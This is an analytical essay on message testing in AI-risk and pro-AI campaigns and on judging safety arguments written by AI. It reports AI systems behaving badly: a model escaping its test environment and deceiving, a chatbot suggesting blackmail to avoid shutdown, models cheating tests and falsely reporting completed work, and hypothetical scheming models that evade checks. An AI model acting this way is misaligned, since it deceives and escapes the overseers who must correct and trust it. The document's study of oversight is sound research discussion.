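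*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the later, larger tests, run by the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction. Each of 1,063 Americans saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

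Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about extinction came last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect. Mental health scored poorly mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, people chose the mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can greatly lower a theme's average score. The exact ranking is therefore less reliable than the large gap between jobs and extinction.

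People who find a message compelling may still do nothing about it. In its proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the British research group Social Change Lab sought funding for message tests, with a budget of $52,750. In a trial it published in March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and over a quarter of them went on to sign a real petition. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. Extinction also came last in an American test, which had no environmental messages.

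In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen to a script. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how the script changed between two rounds. The first version supported fear of catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second version replaced the warnings with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and Engagious reports that it had a sizable persuasive effect. The firm also replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber", which users did not think was true of themselves, with the claim that AI is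 "dehumanizing", which scored much better.

### Paying people who already have an audience

Some groups also pay for trusted messengers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for experienced video creators. Fellows had to devote 60 percent of their content during the programme to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 projects through its own creator scheme and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

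Videos on the British nonprofit ControlAI's own channel had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration brought 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of *SciShow*, Hank Green's popular science programme, brought 1.8 million. Green said that he takes a range of views seriously but leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. Viewers who trust Green should therefore not take the episode as his endorsement of that fear, although its factual claims may be sound.

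Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, told an audience at the fellowship about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly at first. Spartz then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", using a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

### Persuading people to accept AI

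Teneo, a corporate communications consultancy, ran a better-controlled experiment for the other side. For *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), it randomly assigned 2,004 British adults to six groups. Five groups each read one argument for AI of about 150 words, and the sixth read nothing. All participants then said whether they supported the increasing use of AI in the UK.

| Argument | Supported more use of AI | Found the argument believable |
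|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | |
| AI will make Britain a global success | 48% | 56% |
| AI can make everyone better off | 46% | 43% |
| AI will revolutionise public services | 56% | 64% |
| AI will transform everyday life | 52% | 57% |
| AI can be developed safely and responsibly | 45% | 63% |

Only the argument about public services made a statistically clear difference to support, and people who liked it mostly mentioned shorter waits and less paperwork in the National Health Service. Readers found the safety argument almost as believable, but it did not raise support. Teneo takes this as proof that companies should measure changes of opinion instead of asking people which arguments they agree with. A company that follows this advice will replace some arguments that people believe with others that change their opinions.

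Political committees spend far more than any of these tests cost. One of them, Leading the Future, campaigns for rapid AI development and lighter regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to a Fox News report carried by WFMD. By June 2026 it had raised over $100 million and entered nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). It had $31.5 million at the end of that month, after giving $10 million each to two affiliates, Think Big and American Mission, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Meta set up its own committee, partly to counter state laws on AI.

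The committees that want more regulation belong to Public First, a network founded by two former congressmen, one Democrat and one Republican, KION reports. The committees had spent $16.6 million on congressional races by June, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Anthropic gave Public First $20 million, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while vast resources went to opponents of regulation.

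Many of the advertisements never mention AI. NBC News found that in the first primaries of 2026 both networks campaigned on other divisive issues, using conservative or progressive messages depending on the voters. The Texas Tribune (2026) found the same in Texas, where American Mission was the biggest AI-related spender by mid-March. These advertisements may determine who writes the rules, but they give voters no argument about AI.

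### The case for discounting the alarm

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has made the main case against the campaigns that warn about AI. Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy* summarises two of Weiss-Blatt's articles. Weiss-Blatt argues that groups such as the Campaign for AI Safety tested which stories would best convince people that AI will cause extinction, then adapted the wording to each audience. "Dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. In Weiss-Blatt's account, the groups then cited the public alarm they had helped to create when they asked governments for severe restrictions.

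Weiss-Blatt's review of that year, Techdirt's *2023*, counts half a billion dollars from effective altruism organisations for work on existential risk from AI, most of it from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. A sequel, Techdirt's *2024*, calls the result a "top-down movement" that depends on a few billionaires. On this account, the public hears about extinction so often because donors paid for the warnings, and the number of warnings is poor evidence of danger.

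In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He therefore asks whether a group's position is consistent as well as whether its argument is good.

Both critics are right that a successful test shows what moves people. The winning message's success is weak evidence for its claim, as it is when a persuader shows only the best of many drafts. How much to discount the message depends on what the test selected.

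### What the tests changed

Message testing can change an argument's wording without changing its claim. Someone may say "dangerous AI" to one audience and "superintelligent AI" to another, then give both the same argument, and listeners need only ignore the tone of the phrase. When Engagious replaced "dumber" with "dehumanizing", it changed the claim too. Researchers can measure whether people who use AI lose skills, but it is hard to say what would show that AI is not dehumanizing. The new claim replaced one that listeners doubted, but they can hardly check it, so they should give it little weight until someone says what it predicts.

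Emphasis is harder to correct for, because every statement may be true. Suppose 100 million young people use chatbots. If one in ten million comes to serious harm, there will be about ten cases, and if one in 100,000 does, about 1,000. A campaign that needs one terrible story will find it at either rate, so the story is almost no evidence of how common such harm is. The same goes for an advertisement about a patient whose cancer an AI system caught early.

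A single case can still show that something is possible. The Hugging Face incident shows that AI can escape, which a conservative in a focus group could reasonably have dismissed as science fiction before it happened. This is true however carefully Engagious chose the example, and the incident is better evidence than a chief executive's opinion. It is much weaker evidence for the script's next claim, that AI acting by itself may threaten humanity, because a model that can escape a test may be unable to do that.

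The blackmail experiment shows how selection can build up before a campaigner uses the material. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, complains that a documentary let an interviewee say the model had learned to blackmail "on its own". According to Weiss-Blatt, Anthropic's researchers had put the model under strong pressure and gone through hundreds of prompts before they got that result. Searching for a failure is a sensible way to find out whether it can happen, but a viewer who doesn't know about the search will think the failure is much more common than the experiment can show. The word "murder" in a title will add to that impression.

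Campaigns can also choose which risks to mention. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners begin with jobs, children and relationships, then use the public's concern to win measures such as safety testing and independent audits, which would also help against catastrophe. They admit that this might fail because politicians could stop at parental controls. If a campaign follows this advice, its audience will hear about risks the public already worries about and may never learn why the campaigners themselves are worried. The campaign's emphasis on jobs is then no evidence that job losses are the gravest danger, though a listener can still assess whatever evidence it gives about jobs.

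Even the finding that extinction does not move people depends on the wording. Teneo asked the British public which of six drawbacks of AI was most important. The most popular answer, at 24 percent, was that AI is developing faster than regulation and may do large-scale or irreversible harm in unpredictable ways, which is close to what the campaigners fear. The questions, countries and wording all differed, so neither result shows how the public ranks the risk in general.

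The tests of themes suggest that groups did not poll several conclusions and adopt the most popular, which would have justified heavily discounting the conclusion itself. Extinction scored worst, and the paper by Trippenbach and colleagues advises campaigners not to lead with it but still calls the risk real and severe. If they had been selecting claims for appeal, they would have dropped this one. Groups seem more likely to choose policy demands for their appeal. Engagious's list of proposals includes giving citizens more say over data centres, which has little to do with AI escaping control, but most of the public opposes having a data centre nearby.

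### Whether the belief came before the campaign

The argument that advanced AI could cause extinction is much older than the tests. Weiss-Blatt's own account of the funding begins in 2014, and the Campaign for AI Safety began its surveys in 2023. Those surveys cannot have shaped arguments published years earlier, so readers have no reason to discount the earlier arguments for message testing, though they may have other reasons, such as the way the movement gained and lost members.

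The age of a claim doesn't help readers judge it if a group began making it because of a test. If a group had never mentioned data centres until a poll showed that voters disliked them, its sudden interest would be better evidence of voters' opinions than of problems with data centres. Ng's question about consistency is useful here. A group that has worried about extinction for a decade and now talks only about children has changed its emphasis to be more persuasive, although it may be sincere about both.

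Whether advocates believe a claim matters most when they ask the audience to trust them. Weiss-Blatt notes that many people who signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training did not believe that AI posed an existential risk and signed to draw attention to other dangers. Anyone who treated every signature as evidence of that belief therefore overestimated how many signers held it. But the signers' sincerity did not affect how good the letter's reasons were.

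Some of Weiss-Blatt's best criticisms don't need to be discounted. In the same review of the documentary, she quotes an interviewee's claim that selling a sandwich is more heavily regulated than developing AI. She answers that laws on consumer protection, discrimination, privacy and competition already apply to AI, and cites a statement to that effect by the head of the Federal Trade Commission. A defender might reply that the claim was about developing AI, while most of these laws concern its use. Readers can judge that dispute by reading the laws, without knowing who paid for the film.

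### Warnings from inside the companies

People judge the same warning to be self-serving or against the speaker's interests, depending on what they think the speaker gains from it. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI executives with tobacco companies in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead talk about future catastrophe, which makes present harms such as discrimination look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. Executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 did not observe one themselves. By that September, the president of the European Commission was repeating the warnings of extinction and praising voluntary rules, and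 some months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives more likely noticed that the story worked than planned it together.

This order of events suggests, but does not show, that talk of extinction caused the weakening. The theory also predicts that such talk distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested that prediction in experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. The experiments did not cover politicians, who have less time and are lobbied more.

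Kayser-Bril's theory that the industry uses fear of extinction as a strategy fits some companies at some moments better than it fits the industry as a whole. In 2026, fear of extinction does not appear to be the industry's main strategy. Its largest political network, the committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and their allies, calls people who warn of catastrophe "doomers" and accuses them of holding back American progress, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. Teneo advises the industry to talk about hospital waiting times. The independent researcher Molly White, quoted by Michigan Public, sees the fight between the two political networks as a reflection of the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, so a company's support for regulation can also be self-interested.

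Employees' warnings are harder to explain as marketing. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the letter with several resignations over safety, including Jan Leike's from OpenAI in 2024. Slowing the industry would probably make the signatories' shares worth less, which is a reason to think they are sincere. But they gave up less than people who resign, and if the government set the pace for every company, their own employers would not fall behind rivals.

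Proof of sincerity also provides only limited evidence that AI is dangerous. Suppose 60 percent of the people in these jobs would be alarmed if AI were very dangerous, and 30 percent would be alarmed even if it were not, since people who already worry about AI often choose to work on it. A warning known to be sincere from one of them would then have a likelihood ratio of 2, however much money the speaker gave up. Adding 1,100 names does not add 1,100 independent pieces of evidence, because colleagues read the same papers and talk to one another. The letter would be stronger evidence if the signatories described something they had seen at work that outsiders had not.

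The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* applies a similar test to a man who left Anthropic with dire predictions. It objects that he was new to the company, was not senior and had no impressive technical background, and infers that he joined with the idea of quitting. If so, he gave up less by resigning than it seemed, and he had formed his view before he learned anything inside the company. The evidence is mostly his short tenure, which would also fit someone who was quickly alarmed by the job.

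How far a warning spreads is a poor guide to its truth. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", over 100 million people saw the post within days, about 16 times as many as saw Leike's. Lichtenberg points out that Coxon's argument was not obviously new and that opposition to data centres had prepared the public for it. He cites research on availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, and notes that cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones. Support from researchers still at Anthropic did make Coxon's post more credible. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. His statement about the plan is more useful than his estimate, because an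 employee can know directly whether the company has a plan.

### Claims that AI is safe or that regulation does harm

The same questions apply to people who want AI to advance faster. Teneo selected an argument about hospitals because it raised support for AI by 11 points. That result is not evidence that AI shortens waiting lists, and even if AI does shorten them, that would not show that AI is safe. Teneo's argument for safety did address that question, but a client would now leave it out, since Teneo dropped it for failing to persuade, not for being false. Its absence from the resulting advertisements is therefore not evidence for or against AI's safety.

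Engagious also played its participants a "techno-optimistic" script, and they disbelieved many of its promises about health, food and the economy. This is weak evidence against the optimists, because Engagious was testing the script as the opposition's case while it worked on improving the warnings, and it gives no sign of having revised the optimistic script between rounds. Consultants working for the optimists did find an argument that worked.

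Leading the Future does badly on Ng's test of consistency. It says it exists to elect supporters of AI innovation, yet its early advertisements were about other issues, apparently because those win votes. Public First's committees did the same. The donors may have sincerely believed that regulation would do harm before the campaign began, but investors in AI would tend to favour light regulation whether or not it was good for the public. Their support for a candidate is therefore weak evidence about regulation, and so is Anthropic's support for the other side if rules would suit its business. When Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a New York politician, over an AI safety bill, he treated the attack as a compliment and used it in his campaign. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that the attack gave him a boost. Voters had evidently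 noticed who was paying, which gave them a reason to distrust the committee but not to think the bill was good.

Ng does offer an argument that a reader can check. Ng writes that oil companies spread fear of nuclear power and that the resulting restrictions led to millions of early deaths from air pollution. Ng warns that exaggerated fear of AI could deprive people of its benefits in the same way, and that one unwise state law could slow development across the whole country and perhaps the world. Ng founded an AI education company and so has a stake, but that doesn't change the history of nuclear power. The comparison with AI is weaker, because researchers could count the deaths caused by coal, the known alternative to nuclear power, but nobody can yet count the deaths that a law on AI testing would cause or prevent. The forecast that one state's law could slow AI development worldwide also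 depends on several uncertain steps, as forecasts of catastrophe do, and a reader who discounts one kind of forecast for that reason should discount the other.

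## Research and safety arguments written by AI

A leading proposal for making superintelligent AI safe is to have AI systems do much of the *alignment research*, the work of getting AI to act as people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith supports trying this because people may not have enough time to do the work themselves. But the people deciding whether to release a new model could then be reading an argument for its safety written by an earlier model.

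### Why a proof or an experiment rarely settles the question

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some work, they only have to see whether a number, such as a benchmark score, went up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, which includes mathematics, they can test predictions or check proofs. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasts of the distant future, they mostly have to think about the argument, and people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement that way.

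Much alignment research is normal science. If an AI system reports that a new training method halves the rate at which models cheat on coding tests, other researchers can repeat the experiment. But someone must still decide whether a model that has stopped cheating on tests would behave well if it had the chance to do serious harm. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute point out that nobody can safely test this by giving a model that chance, so safety researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal.

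A proof checker such as Lean can't judge whether a model is safe to release, because nobody knows how to state that claim as a theorem. Exact checking does help in mathematics. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes using Lean to label 152,005 steps in 10,634 proofs without human help. When models were trained to judge proofs in ordinary language, those trained on Lean's labels beat those trained on human labels on four of five benchmarks. No program can supply such labels for an argument about what a model would do with more power.

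Science often recovers from bad judgement by testing ideas again and again. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, and gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's theory of 1905. A mistaken safety argument, however, could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. When an attempt to make a model more capable fails, Carlsmith writes, developers can usually try again. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay adds that developers can measure capability by something as objective as revenue, but can evaluate alignment only by human judgement, which may be faulty.

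Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful. AI systems could begin with experiments that people know how to evaluate, including tests of the methods people would later use to evaluate conceptual work.

### Problems that decision-makers don't see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, calls a safety problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and *illegible* if it is obscure or falls in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a legible problem looks unsolved, but they may well release one while illegible problems remain. Dai concludes that solving legible problems can do harm by bringing the release forward and leaving less time to solve illegible ones.

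A model trained to win such leaders' approval for its safety arguments will learn to answer the objections they raise. It will gain nothing by mentioning problems they wouldn't have thought of, so its case can look complete to them when it isn't.

One commenter on Dai's essay doubted that leaders would stop even for a legible problem. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". The commenter also asked for examples of illegible problems, and suspected that researchers neglect many of them for good reason. The request is fair because, without examples, anyone could reject any safety argument by saying that it overlooks something its readers can't see.

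Dai replied with a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). One item is that AI systems will need to be good at philosophy to help with safety research. Dai hopes future AI advisers might understand the problems that leaders don't. But the leaders would first have to know whether the advisers reason well about philosophy, which is hard to check for the same reasons.

### Why an AI author's mistakes are harder to catch

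Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-written research could be badly misleading even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Some of the remaining mistakes will be unlike any that a person would make. For example, an AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it. A reviewer used to human colleagues might not think to look for that.

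Reviewers may also have to hurry, because AI systems can produce papers much faster than people can read them. A system can write a thousand drafts of one argument and submit the most convincing, which can fool even a judge who rarely accepts a bad draft. Eventually, the arguments may depend on concepts that no person can understand.

Some errors made by current AI systems are easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports from 2026 on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29 percent of samples. The developers could count these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible. They could not count weak arguments about what an experiment implies in the same way.

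### Why agreement among copies adds little

A developer who doubts an AI-written paper can ask for more papers, or have other copies of the model review it. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next model is not *scheming* (covertly pursuing an aim of its own). The papers may all rest on the same theory of how models behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten arguments fail.

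Suppose a developer starts with a 20 percent probability that the model is scheming. Each of ten papers reports a result that is certain if the model isn't scheming and 50 percent likely if it is. If the papers are independent, together they cut the probability to about 0.02 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the theory all ten papers rely on is wrong, in which case all ten results would appear even if the model were scheming. The probability is then about 2.5 percent, roughly a hundred times higher, and a thousand more papers based on the same theory would hardly lower it. The developer could mistakenly treat the papers as independent even if none of them contained an error.

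AI reviewers share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges pick the better of two answers and measured how often they were wrong on the same questions. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The errors of ten judges built from five small models had a correlation of 0.21, making the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges and made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would by chance. Buying reviews from three companies therefore protects a developer less than it seems. Two judges that differed only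 in the random seed used in training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second gained almost nothing.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models judging how pairs of sentences relate supplied only about two independent votes. A judge from the same model family as the argument's author is a particularly poor choice. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same family, because they accept wrong answers that they would also have given.

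Mixing strong and weak models helps somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, twice as many as before, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. The three best models alone reached 93.3 percent, so greater independence can't fully make up for less accurate judges. The test used short questions with known answers, and the models' judgments could be more or less correlated when they review research.

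### What a developer can learn by inspecting the author

People often evaluate an argument and its author together without noticing. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but she is also assuming that Bob couldn't have invented such a good story. A superintelligent Bob could have, so the same alibi from him would be weaker evidence. Someone who finds no flaw in an AI-written argument likewise needs to know what kind of system wrote it.

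A researcher often has good reason to think that a human colleague is trying to do honest work. Carlsmith warns that this may be harder to establish for an AI system. But a developer can inspect one in ways that nobody can inspect a colleague.

The training objective indicates which mistakes to expect. If the developer rewarded reports that impressed reviewers, readers should look for flaws that reviewers tend to miss. Training that rewarded only proofs accepted by Lean didn't push the model to impress reviewers. But the reward doesn't show what the model learned, since a model can do well in training and still pursue something else in a new situation.

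Tests of behaviour can partly fill that gap. If people can grade physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train a model on the first level and see whether it stays reliable on the second, which is some evidence about the third. Carlsmith notes that this fails if the model is scheming, because it could choose to behave well only where people can check. Even if the model is honest, nobody can confirm that it stays reliable on the third level, because nobody can grade its answers there.

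Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives the developer a record to read. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) examines 84,396 such records from 12 models. The researchers gave parts of each record to two small models and measured how often those models then solved the problem. More accurate models tended to write records that helped less, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model ranked eleventh of the 12 for helpfulness, but the third most accurate ranked first, so good models can write useful records. Outsiders often can't read the full reasoning of the best commercial models, because the companies release only summaries. A record may also omit what led to the answer.

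Researchers can also look inside the model. Carlsmith writes that if their tools could show what the model was trying to do, they would have strong evidence that it was doing its best, even when they couldn't evaluate its work. Today's weaker tools might at least rule out some kinds of deception. Neither kind of tool would show that the model's argument is right, because a sincere model can be wrong. A sufficiently capable scheming model might also learn to disguise its internal activity.

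The developer can also rerun the AI that wrote the argument. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) proposes procedures in which the checker returns a model to an earlier point in a conversation and asks it something else. Unlike a human witness, the model doesn't remember the first question, so it can't use its earlier answer to stay consistent. This can expose a model that changes its account to suit the question, but not one that makes the same mistake every time.

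The developer can do all this more easily than anyone else. A regulator who can't run the tests has to rely on a report from the company that wants to release the model. She may know less about the author than the councillor knows about her consultant, whose fee is on record.

### A safety case built on debate

A *safety case* is a developer's structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Developers of other hazardous technology have long written them, and Google DeepMind has committed to writing them for AI systems that cross certain capability thresholds. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that AI researchers have adopted the term without the practice behind it. Engineers in established industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while safety cases for AI have tended to be written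 after development to justify release. An author who starts from the conclusion that a system is safe and then looks for support is like Yudkowsky's clever arguer, who wrote his conclusion first.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case for an AI system that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. One copy of the system talks to staff but can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends out something like a research paper, and is then reset. Developers train the system with prover-estimator debate. The safety case makes four claims.

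The first claim is that training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as it can. Developers can watch for the point where further training stops helping. But the system might have avoided trying some winning strategies, such as an objection it didn't want people to learn about, so that training never reinforced them. Buhl and colleagues call for guarantees against this and say nobody yet knows how to get them. They think this is the main way training could fail, but they describe that as mostly a hunch and leave the space for evidence blank.

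The second claim is that a system which plays the game well will usually be correct. Buhl and colleagues support it by comparing debate with an imaginary procedure, far too impractical to run, that follows every possible argument and counterargument and asks for a human verdict at the end of each. A mathematical proof could show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure. Whether the procedure itself finds the truth depends on the human verdicts. Random errors should cancel out over many verdicts, but shared biases will not. Researchers can measure people's errors in mathematics, where the answers are known, but people may make different errors elsewhere. The argument also lacks evidence for the stability condition from the theory of debate, which requires that small errors don't change the conclusion.

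The third claim, that the system won't become much less accurate in use, depends less on judgement. Developers would keep holding debates about its actions and retraining it on the results. They would have to show that they had set this up properly and did it often enough.

The final claim in the safety case is that the few remaining errors can't add up to a disaster. Suppose the system takes 10,000 actions before each reset, and about ten of them, or 0.1 percent, are bad. If sabotage would take at least fifty bad actions to succeed, the company is probably safe. But the figure of fifty would come from experts imagining how an attack might work, and they could overlook an easier one. A paper might also mislead readers without containing a false statement. And the calculation works only where a few errors do little damage, which Buhl and colleagues doubt will be true of the most dangerous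 systems.

They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". Since then, researchers have published the debate method that the sketch relied on and trained models with simpler forms of debate, but both advances still require accurate human verdicts. A year later, Bowkis and colleagues, who include three of the sketch's four authors, raised a further problem. Existing methods break a claim into parts and assume that the answers are easy to combine. A safety assessment has to combine many uncertain findings that may be wrong for the same reason, as in the example of the ten papers, and no current method does that well. Some parts are also matters of judgement, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one.

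### Training models to write for weaker readers

If judges can't be made much better, developers can try to make arguments easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model at OpenAI to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for right answers. Its solutions became more accurate but harder to follow, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

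Kirchner and colleagues then added a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. They told the larger model, the prover, to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". They rewarded it for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role. After each round, they retrained the verifier on the new solutions, so a trick that had worked once was less likely to work again.

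Over several rounds of training, people got better at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these were as easy to check as the untrained model's and were correct much more often. The same training also made the sneaky solutions harder for people to catch, although that part of the study had design flaws. The training worked poorly when the verifier was as large as the prover, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. That is another reason not to rely on copies of a model to review each other.

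Training for clarity lowered accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. The model trained this way solved about 60 percent of the problems, compared with 80 percent for the one trained only to be right. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoided this loss by using one model to solve the problem and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solution so that a small verifier could check it. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, and accuracy fell only from 57.0 to 56.9 percent. A version of the older method reached only 22.3 percent with the same small models. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. A reader would also be checking the translator's argument, which may differ from how the solver reached its answer.

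The limits of this kind of training are unclear. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) asks whether solutions become harder for people to check as problems get harder, and whether even a helpful prover then starts to use specious arguments. Roytburg and colleagues' results give some reason for concern, since ordinary training has not made the most accurate models' reasoning the most useful to weaker readers.

All of these methods need right answers during training to tell a helpful solution from a sneaky one, and conceptual research seldom has them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on questions that experts can judge but novices can't, or on research that people finished after the model's training cutoff. They also propose having one model hide errors in a collection of papers while a team of people and AI systems looks for them. A developer could then measure how many planted errors the team misses,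 though a model's unintentional mistakes may be of a different kind.
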